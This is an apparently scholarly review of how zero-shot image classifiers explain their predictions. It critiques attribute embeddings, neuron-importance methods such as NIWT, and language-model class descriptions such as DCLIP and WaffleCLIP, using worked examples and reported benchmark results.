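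Each new class requires more annotation work. Mall (2021), in *Field-Guide-Inspired Zero-Shot Learning*, calls full annotation tedious and expensive, especially when it requires an expert, and proposes a system that asks only for the most useful attributes of a new class. Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog breeds, had no attribute annotations. In the deep-feature comparison on that dataset, the hierarchy was the best single source of class embeddings, at 24.3%.

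Attributes also describe appearance more fully than word vectors do. Demirel, Cinbis and Ikizler-Cinbis (2017) point out in *Attributes2Classname* that GloVe places "wolf" closer to "bear" than to "dog". Wolves and bears are both wild animals and turn up in similar sentences, but a wolf looks much more like a dog. A classifier that relies on such vectors has to compensate for similarities that aren't visible in images.

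So the embeddings in the table differ both in whether their entries have names and in how much visual information they hold. Rotating the attribute table would separate these effects, because it would strip the entries of their meaning without changing the information or the accuracy. Akata and colleagues ran a similar experiment by compressing the attributes into combined dimensions. With the smaller Fisher vectors on AWA, 50 unnamed combinations did slightly better than the 85 named attributes. The accuracy seems to come from what the annotators recorded about the animals' appearance, regardless of whether the entries have names.

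Demirel and colleagues found a way to use attributes without describing the unseen classes by hand. Their method first runs ready-made attribute detectors on the photograph. It then averages the word vectors of the attribute names, weighted by the detectors' probabilities, and compares the average with the word vector of each class name. Before any of this, a small network T transforms the word vectors so that names of things that look alike move closer together. Up to a factor that is the same for every class, the score is

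f(x, y) = Σ_a p(a | x) × T(φ_a) · T(φ_y) / ‖T(φ_y)‖

This is a sum with one term per attribute, so it can again be broken down into contributions from named attributes. The term for stripes multiplies the probability that the photograph shows stripes by how closely the word "stripes" is associated with the word "zebra". For an unseen class, no person has checked these word associations. If the transformed vectors put "stripes" close to "horse", the explanation will contain the same mistake.

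### Inspecting several matching matrices

Xian and colleagues looked for reasons in the matrix W instead of the class embedding. Their method, LatEm, learns K matrices and scores a class with whichever matrix gives the highest value:

F(x, y) = max over i of θ(x)′W_i φ(y)

Training works much as in ALE, but each step adjusts whichever matrices produced the scores of the correct and the wrong class, so that different matrices can specialise. For example, one might separate birds by colour and another by beak.

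Xian and colleagues checked whether this had happened by collecting the CUB photographs that scored highest under individual matrices. In the Word2Vec model, the top photographs for one matrix showed birds with long, pointed beaks, those for another showed small birds with brown heads and light breasts, and those for a third showed large black birds. In the GloVe model, three matrices corresponded to blue birds, yellow birds and water birds. The photographs in each group came from several species, and neither model had been trained on attribute labels. They conclude that the results "clearly demonstrate" visually interpretable relations.

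The evidence doesn't justify the word "clearly". They show three matrices per model, although tuning on CUB selected ten for both kinds of word vector, and they judged the groups by eye. People can nearly always name something that a handful of similar birds share, but the matrix may respond to something else. The water birds, for example, are all surrounded by water. The matrix may well respond to the water, as the horse classifier responded to the source tag, but nobody tested this by editing a photograph.

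Even with correct labels, the matrices would explain little about a single prediction. If the long-beak matrix gave the highest score, the reader still wouldn't know why one long-beaked species scored higher than another. The difference between two classes' scores is also harder to interpret than in ALE, because the scores can come from different matrices, and subtracting a score for beaks from a score for colour doesn't isolate any property.

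LatEm improved accuracy with word vectors. On CUB, accuracy with GloVe rose from 24.2% to 32.5%, while accuracy with attributes fell from 50.1% to 45.5%. Some of the improvement on AWA depended on which classes were unseen. The gain with Word2Vec was 9.9 points on the standard split but averaged only 3.0 points over five splits.

### Deleting words from an encyclopaedia article

*Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions* (Ba, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) describes each bird species with its whole Wikipedia article, about 400 words on average. It turns each article into a vector with 9,763 entries, one per vocabulary word. An entry is large if the word is frequent in this article and rare in the others. One network compresses this vector to 50 numbers, another does the same to the image features, and the match score is the dot product of the two outputs.

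Unlike the 50 numbers, which have no names, each of the 9,763 inputs represents a word. The words' contributions don't simply add up, because the network between the words and the score is not linear. Ba and colleagues therefore measured each word's effect by setting its entry to zero, rescaling the vector to its original length, and checking how much worse the classifier became at ranking photographs of that species above photographs of other birds. They treated the words whose removal caused the largest drops as the most important.

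Some of these words, such as "purplish", describe appearance. Another, "tanager", is the name of a group of birds and works much like an entry in a hierarchy. "Variable" was also important, and Ba and colleagues suggest this may be because the word is rare in the articles.

This method has the best claim to faithfulness of the attempts to recover reasons from text, because it changes an input and measures the effect. It identified "variable", which people would be unlikely to include in a list of plausible bird words, and this suggests that the results reflect the classifier rather than people's expectations. However, deleting "purplish" may have little effect if "violet" is in the same article, even if the classifier depends heavily on the colour. The experiment also changes only the text, so it shows that the classifier for this species depends on the word "purplish", but not that it looks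 for purple feathers. Showing that would require recolouring the bird in the image.

The result also describes a class rather than individual photographs, because the drop is an average over the test images. The same words would explain every prediction of that species, even for photographs in which the purple parts are hidden. Ba and colleagues report that the classifier was only around 10% accurate on unseen birds when all the species were possible answers, and they acknowledge that some attribute-based methods did better.

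### Explanations from knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, such as a link from "serval" to "cat family". The labels seem promising for explanations, but a classifier needs vectors, and the usual way of turning the graph into vectors discards the labels. For example, *Zero-Shot Learning with Common Sense Knowledge Graphs* (Nayak and Bach, 2020) uses a network to compute each class's embedding from its neighbours in a graph of everyday knowledge. This takes little human effort, but the network blends the facts together, so no single entry in the vector corresponds to one fact.

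*Explainable Zero-shot Learning via Attentive Graph Convolutional Network and Knowledge Graphs*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues, adds a module, separate from the classifier, that generates the explanation. A network uses WordNet to pass information between related classes and outputs the classifier weights for each unseen class. It also learns attention weights, which determine how much each related class counts. For the serval, an African wild cat, the most important seen classes might be the cat and the cheetah.

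The explanation module then looks up what servals have in common with cats and cheetahs, using a graph of animal attributes and DBpedia, a large database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. It might find that servals share sharp ears with one of them and belong to the cat family like both. It then inserts these facts into sentence templates. The resulting text is meant to explain why features learned from cats and cheetahs also work for servals. It doesn't explain why the classifier called a particular photograph a serval, since the text would be the same for every photograph.

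Geng and colleagues report that the explanations scored well on several metrics and that human evaluators rated them highly. This is evidence only that the explanations are plausible, since the evaluators could not tell whether the classifier used sharp ears at all.

The design suggests that the attributes in an explanation had very little to do with the classifier's prediction. The explanation module is "relatively independent" of the classifier and has no effect on it, which Geng and colleagues present as an advantage because it avoids any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But this also means that deleting "sharp ears" from the attribute graph would change the explanation and leave every prediction the same. Only the choice of seen classes comes from the classifier's own calculation, through the attention weights. The statement that the serval classifier borrowed mostly from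 the cat and the cheetah may therefore be faithful, but the reasons given after it are facts about animals rather than about how the classifier works.

### Zero-shot accuracy as a test of interpretability

People are easily persuaded by good explanations, so it would help to have a test that needs no human judges. Alaniz and Akata propose zero-shot accuracy as such a test in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (2019). They argue that an explanation is useful if it helps to solve another task, and that recognising unseen classes requires interpretable features. The paper is an early version of *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2021).

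One model splits classification between two networks. At each step, the first network selects an attribute, and the second, which receives the image, returns yes or no. The answers form a path through a decision tree, and the first network chooses the class without receiving the image. In one example, the model classified a photograph of a white tiger as a lion after a "no" for stripes at the sixth step.

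Alaniz and Akata trained the model with and without a penalty that ties the answers to human attribute labels. Without the penalty, the model learns its own yes-or-no attributes, which have no names. The two versions are otherwise the same, so comparing them gives a cleaner measure of how much accuracy is lost by using named attributes than comparing attributes with word vectors. In ordinary classification, with photographs of every class, the version without the penalty scored 95.3% on AWA2 and the version with it scored 89.8%. On CUB the scores were 70.6% and 44.7%, though the version with the penalty varied by about six points between runs.

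For the zero-shot test, they used the nameless version. They averaged its answers over all the photographs of a class and used the averages as the class embedding. These are the accuracies on unseen classes, where aPY is a collection of everyday objects and animals:

| Class embedding | AWA2 | aPY | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 41.0% | 34.6% | 25.9% |
| Learned attributes | 54.1% | 36.0% | 43.6% |
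| Human attributes | 66.2% | 38.0% | 47.6% |

Alaniz and Akata take the learned attributes' lead over Word2Vec as a sign that the attributes are interpretable, but the comparison is uneven. The attributes have no names, so using them to describe an unseen class requires running the model on photographs of that class. The resulting embeddings therefore contain visual information about classes that are supposed to be unseen, while Word2Vec embeddings come only from text.

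Another problem with the premise is that recognising unseen classes requires features that carry over from one class to another, but people need not be able to understand them. A rotated attribute table would work exactly as well as the original for this task. The learned attributes scored 54.1% on AWA2, although nobody knows what any of them means.

The test is more useful for ruling things out. Random codes fail it, so a good result shows that the entries capture something the classes share. If a set of named attributes did no better than chance, that would be a good reason to doubt the names.

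For the version with names, Alaniz and Akata checked the answers against human labels. The answers matched the labels 96.2% of the time on AWA2 and 72.9% of the time on CUB. This check has the same weakness that the audit of CUB's annotations found, which is that a model can match class-level labels just by recognising the species. Alaniz and Akata hope that users will notice wrong answers and distrust the prediction. That could work on AWA2, where agreement fell from 97.2% on correctly classified images to 84.0% on misclassified ones. On CUB it fell only from 75.3% to 71.5%, so a wrong answer there gives users almost no warning that the predicted species is wrong.

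## Linking class descriptions to neurons inside the network

ALE and most of its successors match a class description to the image features at the end of the network. By then, the network has merged the colours, textures and shapes it detected earlier into features that separate its training classes. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) instead matches the description to an earlier layer, where a single neuron may respond to something as simple as a bird's white breast. Its method, Neuron Importance-based Weight Transfer (NIWT), adds unseen classes to a network that has already learned the seen ones. It can also list attributes as reasons for a prediction.

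### From a description to a classifier

A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Its importance for a class is a derivative, which gives how fast the class score rises as the neuron becomes more active:

α_c^n = (1 / HW) Σ_i Σ_j ∂o_c / ∂a_ij^n

Here o_c is the score of class c, a_ij^n is the activity of neuron n at position (i, j), and HW is the number of positions.

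Suppose a layer has three neurons that respond to stripes, hooves and grass, although nobody knows this yet. Their activations are a₁, a₂ and a₃. The next layer computes h₁ = a₁ and h₂ = a₂ + 2a₃, and each class score is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. The seen classes are tiger, with weights (2, 0), and horse, with weights (0, 1). The tiger score is then 2a₁, so the three neurons' importances for tiger are (2, 0, 0). The horse score is a₂ + 2a₃, so their importances for horse are (0, 1, 2). Grass matters for horse because the horses in the training photographs stood in pastures.

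NIWT next learns a linear map from class descriptions to importances. With stripes and hooves as the only attributes, tiger's description is (1, 0) and horse's is (0, 1). A map that turns stripes into (2, 0, 0) and hooves into (0, 1, 2) fits both. (Training compares only the directions of the vectors, so these two classes alone wouldn't fix how long the two columns are relative to each other. The example assumes these lengths.)

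Zebra is an unseen class with the description (1, 1), so the map predicts importances of (2, 1, 2). NIWT gives zebra random weights and adjusts them until its importances point in the predicted direction. If the weights start at (−1, 1), the importances are (−1, 1, 2), and their cosine similarity with the prediction is 0.41. When the weights reach (2, 1), the similarity is 1, and the network has a zebra classifier learned without zebra photographs.

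The full penalty for an unseen class is

1 − cos(â_c, a_c) + λ‖w_c − w̄_S‖

where a_c holds the predicted importances, â_c the ones the network currently shows, w_c the new weights and w̄_S the average weights of the seen classes. The last term keeps the new scores on a similar scale to the old ones. On AWA2, it raised accuracy on unseen classes from 33.9% to 41.3% and lowered accuracy on seen classes by about three points.

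Computing importances requires passing images through the network, but the images don't have to show the class in question. Selvaraju and colleagues used random ImageNet photographs, and even random noise worked to some extent. This is possible because importances depend mostly on the class. Across 10,000 AWA2 images, the average rank correlation between the importances of two images was 0.817 within a class and 0.076 between classes.

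The map from class descriptions to neuron importances is the weaker step. On seen classes held out from its training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual importances was only 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting the weights seems to be easier. When Selvaraju and colleagues gave the procedure the true importances of the seen classes, it fully recovered accuracy on those classes, and adding noise ten times the size of the importances did little damage. Random noise may average out during training, though, whereas an error in the map, such as one about hooves, shifts the weights in the same direction every time.

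### Running the map backwards

To explain a prediction, NIWT learns a second linear map, from importances back to attributes. In the example, it must turn (2, 0, 0) into stripes and (0, 1, 2) into hooves. Many maps do this, and the one with the smallest entries is

stripes = 0.5α₁

hooves = 0.2α₂ + 0.4α₃

The importances for zebra, (2, 1, 2), give stripes and hooves a score of 1 each, so the explanation is "has stripes, has hooves". On CUB, the explanation lists the five highest-scoring attributes. For a photograph the network correctly classified as a yellow-headed blackbird, these included a black eye, a yellow throat and black wings.

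NIWT also uses the same map to name single neurons. It enters 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others, then names that neuron after the attribute with the highest score. In the example, the grass neuron gets the name "has hooves". Its score for hooves is 0.4, twice that of the neuron that actually responds to hooves.

### Accuracy

Selvaraju and colleagues compared NIWT with ALE and with Deep Embedding, which uses a deep network to align descriptions with image features. They used two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. In the fine-tuned versions, they trained all layers on the seen classes, and in the fixed versions only the last. These are the harmonic means in the generalized zero-shot test, in percent:

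| Network | AWA2, ALE | AWA2, Deep Embedding | AWA2, NIWT | CUB, ALE | CUB, Deep Embedding | CUB, NIWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | 28.5 | 38.2 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| VGG-16, fixed | 29.5 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-101, fine-tuned | 34.9 | 31.6 | 40.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101, fixed | 33.8 | 42.3 | 27.5 | 34.4 | 29.9 | 17.3 |

NIWT has the best single result on each dataset, but it wins only three of the eight comparisons. Selvaraju and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% on AWA2, which is the gap to Deep Embedding on the fine-tuned VGG-16. Deep Embedding did better on the fixed VGG-16, and the gap to that result is 5.5 points. However, they tuned both baselines, but not NIWT, on the test set for the best possible scores.

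Adding the unseen classes with NIWT also lowered accuracy on AWA2's seen classes. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 75.5% for the fine-tuned VGG-16 and from 90.1% to 38.8% for the fine-tuned ResNet-101.

CUB also has ten captions per photograph, so Selvaraju and colleagues tried describing each species by the average of its captions' Word2Vec vectors. The harmonic mean was 23.6% with VGG-16 and 23.8% with ResNet-101, compared with 37.0% and 27.7% for attributes. The averaged vectors also have no named entries, so mapping importances back to them doesn't directly produce words.

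Later work has surpassed all these scores. *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (2026), which generates artificial image features for the unseen classes, reports harmonic means of 80.4% on AWA2 and 81.2% on CUB. Its score on CUB falls to 59.7% when text vectors of the class names replace the attributes.

At the layer just before the class scores, a neuron's importance is its weight, so NIWT would predict the weights directly from the class description. On AWA2 with VGG-16, this gave a harmonic mean of 1%, compared with 48.1% at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues had expected the poor result, though they add that a linear map may have been too limited for the task.

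*Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (Christensen, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network to predict the last layer's weights directly from class descriptions, and *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses a single linear map. In the CAST paper's comparison on AWA2, the first method reached 51.6% and CAST reached 60.9%. These results aren't cleanly comparable with NIWT's, because CAST uses CLIP's text vectors and scores seen and unseen classes separately. But predicting the weights directly can clearly work, and the main remaining reason to go through the neurons is to get explanations.

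### How good the explanations are

Selvaraju and colleagues report that the listed attributes captured 83.9% of a photograph's true attributes on CUB. This can't be literally true if the lists have five entries. CUB's attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape, and a fully annotated bird has about one attribute from each, so five entries could cover at most about 18% of the bird's attributes. The figure probably means that about four of the five listed attributes were among the photograph's labels.

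Even so, 83.9% is hard to judge without a baseline. Black eyes are common among birds, so a fixed list of common attributes might score well without any network. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common measures of neuron explanations barely change when the concept labels are heavily altered. Selvaraju and colleagues could have run a similar check by shuffling the attribute names before training the inverse map.

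The lists can also be repetitive. In the copy of CUB's attribute list posted by jayelm (2019), 239 of the 312 attributes are colours, mostly of body parts. In one case, the network mistook a yellow-bellied flycatcher for a yellow-throated vireo. The list for one of these species was yellow throat, yellow underparts, yellow breast, yellow belly and yellow as the primary colour, which are all nearly the same property. Both species' lists included yellow underparts and yellow as the primary colour, so these attributes do little to explain why the network predicted the vireo.

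The second evaluation used Grad-CAM, which weights each neuron's activity by its importance to produce a heat map. On average, 80% of the heat fell inside the box around the bird for seen classes and 79% for unseen ones. So the new classifiers depend mostly on the bird, but a box around the whole bird can't show whether they use a yellow throat or a yellow belly. CUB's body-part positions would have allowed that test. In the failure cases, Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that some neurons responded to a yellowish area rather than to the body part they were named for.

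The only evidence for the neuron names is picture examples. In a workshop version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues print a neuron number beside each name in these examples, such as 145 for a black eye and 126 for a yellow throat. Each of the 16 distinct numbers is the attribute's position in CUB's list, counting from zero. This may be just a labelling slip, but readers can't use the numbers to find which neurons to check.

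### Importances and reasons

NIWT's explanations are more likely to be faithful than the knowledge-graph explanations, whose facts about sharp ears had no effect on the classifier. They start from derivatives of the class score, so a classifier that relied on different neurons would have different neuron importances. For an unseen class, the description also helped to set the classifier's weights. If the zebra description had not mentioned hooves, the network in the example would have learned a different zebra classifier.

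But a derivative measures how the score would respond to a change in a neuron, not whether the neuron was active. In the example, zebra's importances are (2, 1, 2) for every photograph, so the explanation for a close-up of a head would list hooves that are outside the picture. Real networks aren't linear, but the correlation of 0.817 within classes suggests that their explanations also vary little from one photograph to the next. Multiplying each importance by the neuron's activity, as Grad-CAM does, would make the list depend more on the photograph.

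Explanations for unseen classes are also somewhat circular. NIWT turns the description into importances, trains the classifier to have those importances, and then turns them back into attributes. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 2) and then (1, 1) again. The result would be the same if the second neuron responded to fences, so getting "has hooves" back is no evidence that the network detects hooves.

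Another weakness of the names is that NIWT learns the inverse map only from the importances of seen classes. As with ALE's attribute columns, the seen classes leave part of the map undetermined, so the split between the hooves and grass neurons in the example was arbitrary. Naming a neuron makes this worse because the input, a single 1 with zeros everywhere else, looks nothing like the importances of a real class. The names are also limited to the attributes in the table, so the grass neuron can't be named correctly if "grass" isn't there.

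*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes giving each neuron a set of possible names, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the right one. This would at least show readers how uncertain a name is.

### What an intervention would need to show

The explanation "The network predicted zebra because of the hooves" contains two claims that need different tests. The first is that the neuron labeled "has hooves" affected the prediction, and the second is that this neuron responds to hooves.

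Testing a neuron's effect on the prediction requires changing the neuron's activity and measuring the class score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* does this with suitable controls.

This 2026 paper uses a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, few of them active at once. The paper's test sets one feature to zero and compares the change in the class score with the change from removing a random feature. The test also runs the autoencoder without removing anything, because the re-expression alone can distort the score. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reducing the "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird.

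Such tests can't show whether a neuron's name is correct. Silencing the grass neuron mislabeled "hooves" would lower zebra's score by a lot, which might seem to confirm that hooves matter. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes the same objection to earlier work that set neurons to zero, and proposes creating images based on the suspected concept to see whether the neuron responds. *LINE* (2026) edits existing photographs with an image generator. Removing a volcano while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged brought the activity of the "volcano" neuron close to zero.

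For the zebra, the test needs one edit that hides the hooves and another that removes the grass. Suppose all three neurons have an activity of 1, so zebra's score is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Covering the hooves lowers the score to 4, but the activity of the grass neuron, which NIWT calls "has hooves", stays at 1. Replacing the grass with sand while leaving the hooves visible lowers that neuron's activity to 0 and the score to 3. The two edits show that the name is wrong, but NIWT's explanation remains "has stripes, has hooves" after each edit.

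The edits should include photographs of unseen classes, where a wrong name is most likely to mislead. Among the seen animals, hooves and grass may nearly always occur together, so calling the grass neuron "has hooves" causes few visible errors. The name can mislead when the unseen class is a camel standing on sand or a rabbit, which has no hooves, sitting on grass.

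## Class descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe almost any class without an attribute table or an expert. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 list the visible features of each class, and used CLIP to compare each photograph with every item on the list. Later papers call this method DCLIP. Its explanation for "tiger" is a list of phrases about features such as stripes and claws, each with a score. Anyone can understand these phrases, unlike the entries of a Word2Vec vector, but later experiments suggest that they add very little to CLIP's accuracy.

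### Scoring a photograph against a list of phrases

The prompt asks GPT-3 which features are useful for distinguishing, say, a tiger in a photo. GPT-3 answers with a list of short phrases, which Menon and Vondrick call descriptors. If D(c) is the list for class c, the class's score for an image x is

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ_{d in D(c)} φ(d, x)

Here φ(d, x) is CLIP's cosine similarity between descriptor d and image x, and |D(c)| is the number of descriptors for class c. The score is the average similarity, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Because the score is an average, an image can lack a few of the features and still score well, and a longer list of descriptors doesn't by itself raise a class's score.

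DCLIP attaches each descriptor to the class name before passing it to CLIP, as in "tiger, which has stripes". Menon and Vondrick do this because many descriptors are relative to the class. For example, a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. But CLIP can then match the class name in each phrase to the image without using the descriptor.

Suppose a photograph of a zebra gets these similarities:

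| Zebra phrases | Similarity | Horse phrases | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra, which has black and white stripes | 0.31 | horse, which has a long face | 0.24 |
| zebra, which has hooves | 0.29 | horse, which has hooves | 0.25 |
| zebra, which has an upright mane | 0.30 | horse, which has a flowing mane | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.30 | Mean | 0.25 |

DCLIP predicts zebra, and its explanation lists stripes first. But "has hooves" also scores 0.04 higher for zebra, although both animals' lists contain it. Divided by three, that difference accounts for about a quarter of zebra's 0.05 lead. In ALE with codes of 0 and 1, a shared attribute cancelled out. Here the two hooves phrases differ only in the animal's name, so the difference between their scores must come from the name. If the names alone scored 0.29 for zebra and 0.24 for the other animal, zebra would have had the same lead without any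 descriptors.

Averaging the similarities also gives the same result as scaling each phrase's vector to length 1, averaging these vectors, and comparing the image with that average. DCLIP therefore still represents each class with one vector, as CLIP does, and the descriptors only change that vector.

Menon and Vondrick call the method "explainable by construction", because CLIP has to score the descriptors before it can predict a class. They also report that the method raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that most of the studies below also use, from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 48.9% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. On CUB's birds, accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.6%.

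They reported errors by both GPT-3 and CLIP. GPT-3 described the taste and smell of jackfruit, which an image can't show. For ImageNet's "Vespa" class, a scooter, it described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. Two of the ten images that CLIP matched best to "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" showed Chow Chows, a breed of dog.

### Random words in place of descriptors

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of the descriptors was responsible for the gain. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name and the form of the sentence but replaces each descriptor with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". They also tried giving every class the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptors, and swapping whole lists between classes. These are the average accuracies over eight datasets:

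| What follows the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP) | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for that class (DCLIP) | 58.6% |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptors for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for a different class | 55.0% |

Random text did as well as the descriptors, though with two other versions of CLIP it scored 0.2 and 0.6 points lower. WaffleCLIP's score, like DCLIP's, breaks down into one term per phrase, but a random phrase such as "jmhj, !J#m" doesn't explain why an image was classified as a waffle.

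Roth and colleagues think most of the gain comes from averaging. Each ending moves the phrase's vector in a slightly different direction, and the average keeps what the phrases share, which is the class name. Adding random noise directly to CLIP's class vectors didn't help, so the variation has to be in the text.

The original gain was also partly due to a weak baseline. When Roth and colleagues began every prompt with CLIP's usual "A photo of a", CLIP scored 62.0% on ImageNet and DCLIP 63.1%, which reduced the improvement from 4.5 points to 1.1.

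The last row of the table is the best evidence that the descriptors affect CLIP's scores. Swapping the lists lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, to below the level of CLIP without descriptors. Roth and colleagues note that the lists often contain keywords specific to a class, so some of this drop may come from what are, in effect, class names attached to the wrong class. They also found that GPT-3's descriptors change more of CLIP's predictions than random text does, both correcting errors and introducing new ones.

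On CUB, however, swapping descriptors between species left accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. If a crow had a cardinal's description, the classifier would be right just as often, but its explanations would be plainly wrong. Readers would most want descriptions for classes like bird species, whose names mean little to most people.

A broad category can help more than a list of details. Adding one term for the whole dataset, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised CLIP's average to 59.0%, higher than DCLIP's. This was mostly because of a large gain on the satellite images. But the term's meaning doesn't always matter, since "land use" worked slightly better than "bird" on CUB.

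### Removing the class name

Accuracy can rise even when the descriptors are random text. The opposite test removes the class name and gives CLIP only the descriptors. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's accuracy using class names with its accuracy using only GPT-3's attributes, without further training.

| Dataset | Class names | Attributes only |
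|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday objects and animals) | 54.49% | 30.07% |
| Flowers | 60.19% | 9.80% |
| ImageNet-Animals (ImageNet's 397 animal classes) | 59.44% | 9.13% |
| Stanford Cars | 57.87% | 5.42% |

Accuracy with the attributes is 9.13%, compared with about 0.25% for guessing among 397 animals, so the attributes carry some information. But it is less than a sixth of the accuracy with the names. The drop is smallest on CIFAR-100, whose classes include things as different as beds and whales.

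Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, ran a similar test with four networks of the CLIP type. These are their results on CUB with short descriptors in DCLIP's style:

| Network | Name only | Name and descriptors | Descriptors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 3.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.6% | 57.7% | 5.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 62.6% | 63.7% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 68.3% | 68.7% | 5.9% |

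From the first network to the last, accuracy on birds rises by almost 17 points with names but stays close to 5% with descriptors alone. Longer, freer descriptions raised accuracy to between 15% and 20% on CUB. On Food101, a collection of dishes, they reached 55.7% with ViT-B/32, not far below the 62.1% for names. The drop in accuracy without names is therefore severe for birds and cars, but not for every dataset.

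Low accuracy without names could mean that the descriptions are too vague to tell species apart, since many birds have, for example, black wings. Baron and colleagues therefore also tested single properties. They gave CLIP one correct statement about a species, such as "a bird with red wings", and five false ones that changed only the colour, shape or size. CLIP chose the correct statement 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-4-vision, which can answer questions about images, chose correctly 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of property. It may have recognised some of the species and relied on what it learned about them in training, so its score doesn't prove that every property was visible. CLIP's score is still low for a model whose explanations would consist of such properties.

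A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the descriptions were used. Every DCLIP phrase includes the class name, so the accuracy could come from the name, with averaging over phrases making its score more stable and the descriptors contributing little. A high score for "zebra, which has stripes" would then mostly measure how well the image matches "zebra", and explaining that match would require another method that splits the class name's score into concepts.

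Training a classifier on top of the attribute scores restores the accuracy, but nonsense phrases work almost as well as real attributes when there are many of them. Yan and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP's similarities to 512 phrases, with no class names as inputs. It reached 75.8% on ImageNet-Animals with GPT-3's attributes and 75.1% with nonsense phrases. They suggest that the vectors of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in the image's vector. The named scores are then like a rotated attribute table, which keeps the information but whose entries may not mean what their labels say. With only four phrases, the attributes did better than nonsense, 8.8% to 3.8%, because four random directions preserve very little.

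### Several vectors per class

Some evidence does favour descriptions. Menon and Vondrick added two classes to ImageNet, the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal. Both became famous only after CLIP was trained. With GPT-3's descriptors, all the new images were among the ten best matches for their class. With names alone, CLIP found none of the Wordle images and only one picture of the ship, which had its name painted on the side. Descriptions therefore helped where CLIP had not learned the name, though the test covered only two classes with a handful of images each.

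The original descriptors for "wedding" required a groom in a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick edited them to allow a dashiki or a kimono, accuracy on wedding photographs from other cultures improved considerably. Like the word deletions of Ba and colleagues, this is more direct evidence that the wording affects classification than an overall gain in accuracy is.

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) argues that DCLIP wastes its descriptors by averaging over them. Members of a class can look very different. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. Averaging over all the descriptors favours typical pears, because puréed pears match few of them.

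Their method has a language model list many kinds of attribute for each class, including its varieties, its possible states, the objects and places that often appear with it, and the region where someone might have taken the picture. This gives hundreds of phrases per class. CLIP compares the image with all of them, but the class score is the average of only the k highest similarities:

s(c, x) = (1/k) Σ_{d in T_k(c, x)} φ(d, x)

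T_k(c, x) contains the k phrases of class c that best match image x, so the phrases used to score a class can differ between images. Normally k is 16. Suppose instead that k is 2, and that a picture of pear purée has similarities of 0.32 and 0.30 with two phrases about purée and 0.20 with each of eight phrases about whole pears. The pear class scores 0.31, the average of the top two similarities. Averaging all ten would give 0.222. If the competing class "apple sauce" scored 0.27, the classifier would predict pear only when using the top-two average.

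Moayeri and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with labelled variation, such as the state of an object or the country where the picture was taken. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, a later model that also compares images with text, and the table shows averages over both. CHiLS is an earlier method that divides each class into subclasses and gives extra weight to the one that fits best.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst 20% of classes |
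|---|---|---|
| Class names | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| DCLIP | 72.7% | 45.4% |
| WaffleCLIP | 73.4% | 45.0% |
| CHiLS | 74.1% | 46.0% |
| Average of the top 16 | 74.8% | 47.5% |

The new method is best in both columns. On nine other datasets it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 60.7% to 62.6% and BLIP-2's from 53.3% to 53.9%. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that it improves interpretability "at no cost to performance", which is true compared with these baselines.

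They also call the explanations faithful, because the 16 phrases shown are exactly those that produced the class score. This improves on DCLIP, which lists the same descriptors for every photograph of a class. But the list shows only which phrases entered the calculation. As in DCLIP, a phrase such as "pear puree" contains the class name, so its score may come from "pear", "puree" or both. The WaffleCLIP baseline averages all its random phrases, so the comparison doesn't show how well random phrases would do if only the best 16 counted.

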